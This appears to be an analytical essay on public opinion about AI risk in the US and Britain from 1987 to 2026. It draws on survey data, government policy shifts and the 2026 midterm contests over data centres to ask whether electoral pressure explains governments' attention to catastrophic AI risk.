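### Unease since 1987

Americans were pessimistic about AI decades before most of them could use it. In 1987 the survey firm Cambridge Reports/Research International asked whether AI would do society more good or more harm. Thirty-nine percent expected more harm, 20 percent more good, and 29 percent about equal amounts. When Monmouth University repeated the question in 2015 and January 2023, the share expecting more harm was barely higher. By 2023 the share expecting more good had fallen to 9 percent, and the share expecting equal amounts had risen to 46 percent. The question does not mention catastrophe, and many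 of the pessimists were probably thinking of lost jobs. Still, about four in ten Americans chose the most pessimistic answer each time, and for nearly all of those 36 years their government showed little sign of sharing their view.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, asked specifically about very advanced AI. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the study between 6 and 14 June 2018. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than today's median human at each one. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the same study, those tasks included answering subtle common-sense questions like those travel agents get. Respondents were told to ignore jobs that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury duty.

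The median respondent saw a 54 percent chance that such machines would exist by 2028. About 34 percent expected their long-run effect on humanity to be bad, with 22 percent choosing "on balance bad" and 12 percent choosing "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 26 percent expected a good or extremely good effect, and 18 percent did not know.

On this measure the public was more pessimistic than AI researchers. In a survey of researchers that Zhang and Dafoe used for comparison, the average respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 9 percent chance and extremely good ones 27 percent. Researchers spread probabilities over several outcomes, while members of the public picked one. But when the Center for the Governance of AI put both sets of answers on a scale from −2 to 2, researchers averaged 0.08 and the public −0.17.

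This pessimism produced little public demand for action. Only 27 percent opposed developing high-level machine intelligence, while 31 percent supported it and 29 percent were neutral. Since 34 percent thought the technology would be bad for humanity, at least 7 percent expected harm but did not oppose developing it. Respondents also rated 13 problems that AI might cause, and put surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy at the top. When Zhang and Dafoe showed some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity, it did not change their views on military investment in AI or cooperation with China.

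At the time, Zhang and Dafoe wrote that technologists and policymakers had begun to discuss AI more often, but that public opinion "has not shaped much of these conversations". They expected the public to become more influential.

### Careful management

In the same 2018 survey, 82 percent agreed that AI or robots need careful management. *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, reports that 91 percent of 4,000 Americans surveyed between 17 January and 8 February 2023 agreed with the statement about AI. The share who "totally" agreed had risen from 52 to 71 percent. In Europe, total agreement had risen from 53 percent in a 2017 survey, which asked about AI and robots together, to 68 percent.

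These rises are too large to be due to chance, and the American interviews ended seven weeks before the pause letter made news. The rises are therefore some of the better evidence that opinion hardened before experts and officials began to warn of catastrophe in 2023. ChatGPT may have caused part of the change, since it had been available for seven weeks when the interviews began.

But this opinion seems unlikely to have put pressure on anyone. Few people would argue for careless management, and Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the statement invites agreement. The statement also doesn't specify a policy, so a minister who published a strategy, funded a research centre or wrote a code of ethics could fairly claim to be managing AI carefully.

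Governments worked on AI before 2023 even though voters were not demanding it. American federal bodies, for example, had published dozens of AI strategy documents. If weak electoral pressure explained the neglect of catastrophic risk, it should have kept all of AI off the agenda. But officials took up some parts of AI policy and left out catastrophe, so they must have had another reason.

Governments prepare for other dangers that few people vote on. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to find out if it could change the asteroid's course. Asteroids were unlikely to make a president lose an election, but scientists could point to a recognised danger and had a test they could carry out.

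### What else was missing before 2023

Before ChatGPT, most people's direct experience of AI was of much simpler products. In January 2023, 46 percent of Americans told Monmouth University that they used voice recognition, such as Siri or Alexa, at least once a week. Ministers who knew AI mainly through such products would have had little reason to fear losing control of it. That could explain the neglect, and the release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 could explain why it ended when it did. Yet in 2018, before the public could try anything like ChatGPT, it gave better-than-even odds that machines would outperform people at almost everything within ten years. Officials may have needed more convincing than voters, or voters may have been guessing, with nothing at stake if they were wrong.

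Public warnings from experts were less clearly missing before 2023. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk both warned about AI in the 2010s, but neither was an AI researcher, and an official who raised the subject in 2019 might have had to defend a celebrity's opinion. In 2023 leading researchers and company heads signed the extinction statement, so officials could quote the developers themselves, as Sunak did. This change in who was giving the warnings explains both the neglect and the turn fairly well, but it is not independent of the technology, because some experts may have spoken out only after seeing what the new systems could do.

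Organised advocacy explains less of the change in government attention. Specialists concerned about catastrophic risk were already working in Britain and Washington while governments neglected it. Few groups tried to mobilise voters before 2023, which may be why widespread public unease produced little political pressure. But the AI Policy Institute opened too late to have started the government turn.

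The products and the warnings changed within a few months of each other, so the events of 2023 don't show how much each contributed to the government turn. Salience hardly changed, so it is a poor explanation for the turn, even if low salience helped make the earlier neglect possible.

### Concern and policy after 2023

By 2024 the products, the warnings and the campaign groups all existed. If rising public concern had driven the turn, policy should have continued to follow that concern as it rose, fell or held steady.

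In Pew Research Center surveys, concern about AI in daily life stayed close to its August 2023 level until June 2026. In YouGov's surveys, concern about extinction from AI dipped in early 2025 but recovered within months.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. This moved US policy from the right-hand column of the table towards the left, without any comparable fall in concern.

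Voters had a part in this, since they had just changed the president and so given power to people with different views on AI. But so few voters named technology as an important problem that hardly any can have chosen Trump in order to cancel an order on AI safety.

Britain moved less far. The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its main statement on AI, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, was about using AI to improve public services and raise productivity. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, found that support for regulating AI was equally high among Britons with left-wing and right-wing views. A government that followed opinion would have had no ideological reason to hold back from regulation. But because the two sides agree,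 a minister who disappoints supporters of regulation need not lose them to the other side unless it promises to do more.

American voters were in a similar position. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, report that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The next highest figure among 12 subjects was 33 percent, for the budget deficit. A voter who is worried about AI but thinks the parties are equally bad on it has no obvious way to vote on that concern. Either party could have seen this as an opportunity, but by July 2026 neither had taken it, or few people had noticed if one had.

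### AI as an issue in the 2026 midterms

Some observers expected AI to matter more in the American elections of 3 November 2026. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* predicted that AI would become an everyday concern for voters, affecting prices, jobs and political power, and cited a poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively.

Several organisations measured how much AI mattered to voters that year. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts chose the issue Congress should make its top priority. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked for the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country. Daniller and colleagues asked registered voters to say in their own words what they most wanted candidates to talk about, and Gallup continued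 its long-running *Most Important Problem* series.

Two more polls come from news reports. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News survey about data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, on what voters told his firm after the election.

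| Source | When in 2026 | What people chose or named | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March–September | Technology as the most important problem | 1% or less every month |
| Navigator Research | May | AI as the top priority for Congress | 1% |
| Echelon Insights | June | AI as the biggest issue | 1% (4% as first or second) |
| Daniller and colleagues | July | AI as the issue for candidates to discuss | Below 4% |
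| NBC News, cited by Reason | October | AI data centres as the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal, cited by Mills | After the election | AI as what drove their vote | 1% |

All of these polls asked people to choose one or two issues or to name whatever came to mind. Their results agree closely, even though Cygnal, Navigator Research and Echelon Insights listed AI as an answer and Gallup did not. Three and a half years after the pause letter, the share of Americans who put AI first was only slightly higher than in April 2023.

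According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, the firm Blue Rose Research found that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. AI could outrank all three and still be the main concern of very few people, because in Gallup's September poll guns were below half a percent, and abortion and the environment were at 1 percent each, level with technology. Such rankings can also understate an issue's effect on votes, since people who seldom call abortion the country's biggest problem may still refuse to vote for a candidate who disagrees with them about it.

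### The vote against data centres

A different kind of question produced a very different result. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit polls, though not the most important issue. Voters can call any number of issues a major factor, so an issue qualifies much more easily than when they must choose just one. People also tend to agree that a subject matters when a pollster brings it up.

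Actual votes are stronger evidence. According to Mills, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests about data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. These contests took place where people were already arguing about data centres, so they don't represent the whole country. But Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little partisan difference in how those areas voted.

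Politicians responded to opposition to data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line positions in the platforms of Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Governors Greg Abbott, a Republican who lost in Texas, and Josh Shapiro, a Democrat re-elected in Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. At a Newsweek webinar that Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, took this shift as a sign of growing public resistance but acknowledged he had not seen the governors' private polls.

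It is less clear that the issue decided who won. By Newsweek's count in *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of speeding up AI. We would need the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts to know whether those records lost them their seats. Republicans in Congress leaned towards supporting data centres on average, so many of those who kept their seats probably had similar records. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, and suggests that so many candidates had turned against data centres that it was hard to stand out. Candidates who were already behind may also have been more willing to try the subject. Voters were more concerned about the economy, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find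 Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (2026).

Reason also argues that polls on voters' top issue understate the anger, because voters mainly feared that data centres would raise electricity prices, and many would have named the cost of living instead. This is plausible, but it makes the result less relevant to catastrophic AI risk, because people who vote against a data centre over their electricity bills are not asking the government to prevent human extinction.

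Mamo also heard voters complain that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and young union members in Michigan told him they feared for their careers. Persily thought that AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other risks had added to the anxiety. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, and from 61 to 73 percent among adults under 30. If AI is becoming a voting issue, it is because voters are worried about jobs and bills.

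Cygnal's other finding resembles the 2018 results. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Eight years earlier, large majorities also wanted AI managed carefully, but few people in either case made AI their main concern.

### What politicians expected

Electoral pressure depends on what politicians think voters will do, and a survey of senior congressional staff comes close to measuring that. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (April 2026), only 6 percent of them put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living. The share naming AI was similar among Democratic staff (7 percent) and Republican staff (5 percent).

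So few congressional staff expected AI to be a leading issue in 2026 that it would be surprising if many more had expected it in 2023, when no election was near and there was no revolt against data centres. This counts against putting 2023 in the bottom row of the table. It does not rule out latent opinion, because staff were asked which issues would matter most, not which might suddenly matter after an accident.

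The staff also seem to have underestimated how fast opinion could harden. According to Reason, data centres were practically a non-issue as late as 2025, but a year later more than half of voters said the subject was a major factor in their choice. It would have been reasonable for a politician in 2023 to worry about a sudden change in public opinion.

The difference was probably how easily voters could see the problem and find someone to blame. Arnold's conditions for arousing inattentive voters fit a data centre well. The building is near people's homes, the electricity bill comes every month, and residents can find out who approved the permit. Before 2023, catastrophic AI risk had no visible harm and no responsible official, and it still has neither in a form most voters would recognise.

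No government has yet faced voters ready to remove it over catastrophic AI risk, so there is no direct way to know whether such pressure would have ended the neglect sooner. The speed with which candidates turned against data centres suggests it would have. The lack of pressure probably did make it politically safe for ministers to ignore the danger in 2019 or 2021, but it was still safe in 2023, when they began paying attention to it.
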